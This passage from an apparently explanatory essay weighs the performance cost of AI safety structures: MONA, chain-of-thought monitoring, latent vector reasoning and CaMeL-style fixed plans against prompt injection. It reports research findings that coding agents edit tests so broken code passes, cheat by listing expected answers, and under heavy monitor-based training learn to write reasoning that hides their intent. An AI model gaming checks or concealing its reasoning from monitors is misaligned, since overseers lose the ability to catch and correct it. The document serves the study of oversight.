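MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that just lists the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA "probably unnecessary" for the systems of early 2025, and recommend better monitoring first. They developed the method for systems whose plans people can no longer judge by watching the results.

### Keeping reasoning in language

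Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In latent reasoning, as *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) defines it, the model keeps its intermediate thinking as vectors and writes only the answer.

Written reasoning is useful for catching misbehavior. When a coding agent edits a test file, for example, the edit may look routine, but the reasoning before it may show that the agent is trying to make broken code pass. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The company treats this monitoring as one layer of defense alongside safety training, behavioral tests and code review, according to its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

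*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind the 2025 post, introduced a set of tests of how easily a model can be monitored, including whether a monitor can tell that the model cheated. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the current scale didn't make monitoring much harder. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. OpenAI has since released many of the tests and published results for models from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

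#### What readable reasoning costs

To keep a system safe, developers may have to forgo an available improvement. In *CoT Monitoring*, another OpenAI paper, researchers added a monitor of the chain of thought to the training reward. With light training, the agents became more capable and better aligned. With heavier training, they kept cheating and learned to write reasoning that hid their intent. The paper uses the term "monitorability tax" for what developers lose by not training strongly on the reasoning itself. Developers using MONA also give up a training signal so that the system doesn't learn to fool them.

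Ordinary training doesn't guarantee readable reasoning either. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor, but that this depends strongly on the training data. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that written reasoning often helps a model but is often an imperfect report of how it reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether people can follow the text and whether it includes every step the answer needs, but these measures don't establish that the model actually reasoned that way.

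Safety structure may also give up performance that models could gain by reasoning in vectors. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that written reasoning, like text messages between agents, inevitably loses information that vectors could carry.

The gains measured so far from reasoning in vectors are modest. The coding model in *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) can process its internal representation again before it writes anything. One extra pass worked best, and by itself it raised scores on hard reasoning tests by less than 10 points. In this case, vectors worked best as an addition to language: when the model also wrote out its reasoning, the combined gain exceeded the sum of the two separate gains. The latent model in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* learned from written chains of thought, so it still depended on readable reasoning during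 training.

If vectors become much better, developers will lose some oversight, though perhaps not all. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that models that reason in continuous spaces limit what people can see, and suggests studying hybrids that keep part of the reasoning visible. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that latent reasoning isn't always harder to monitor. When researchers translated the hidden steps into words and trained monitors on them, the monitors caught up on math problems but not on question answering.

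### Which restrictions turned out to be expensive

All these structures exist to prevent harm, which answers the first question of the four-question test. The table covers the other three and adds the cost:

| Structure | What it restricts | Value as models improve | Can an outsider check it? | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about tools and data | Actions | Mostly holds | Yes | From nothing to about 42 points |
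| CaMeL's fixed plan | Planning | Holds, though strong models resist more known attacks | Yes | About 5 to 44 points in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests |
| MONA | What training rewards | Probably rises | Partly | Unmeasured where the outcome reward is sound |
| Readable reasoning | Form of reasoning | Depends on training | Partly | Small measured gains forgone, plus some computation |

The measured results only partly support the idea that the kind of restriction determines how much performance is lost. If it did, rules about tools and data would cause only small losses, and the other structures would fall further behind as models improved.

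Rules about actions don't always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Hong and colleagues' code checks didn't, but the broad rules of Costa and colleagues halved an ordinary agent's score. The main difference is how much of the work a rule affects. Unlike a refund limit, a rule against acting on outside information affects most of what an email assistant does. Such a rule doesn't specify how the agent solves a problem, but it rules out many correct solutions.

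MONA fits the bitter lesson's prediction best in theory, because it replaces learning from results with human foresight, but nobody has measured how much performance it loses. Readable reasoning also restricts how a model thinks, but it has reduced measured performance only a little so far. That could change quickly if someone finds a way to train models to reason at length in vectors without written examples.

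In CaMeL's results, the loss from a fixed plan mostly shrank with stronger planners, whereas Sutton would expect a built-in way of working to hold a better model back more. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since GPT-5.5 already completed 87% of the adapted AgentDojo tasks without CaMeL, which left little room for an unprotected agent to pull ahead. On the harder computer tasks, Claude kept only 28% of its successes on the first attempt, so the loss may move to harder work, as the benefits of harnesses did in Starace's experiment.

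On the adapted AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 with CaMeL completed 73% of the tasks, somewhat fewer than GPT-4.1 completed without CaMeL. A developer can make up that loss by waiting for a better model, but a competitor that doesn't use CaMeL will get the better model too.
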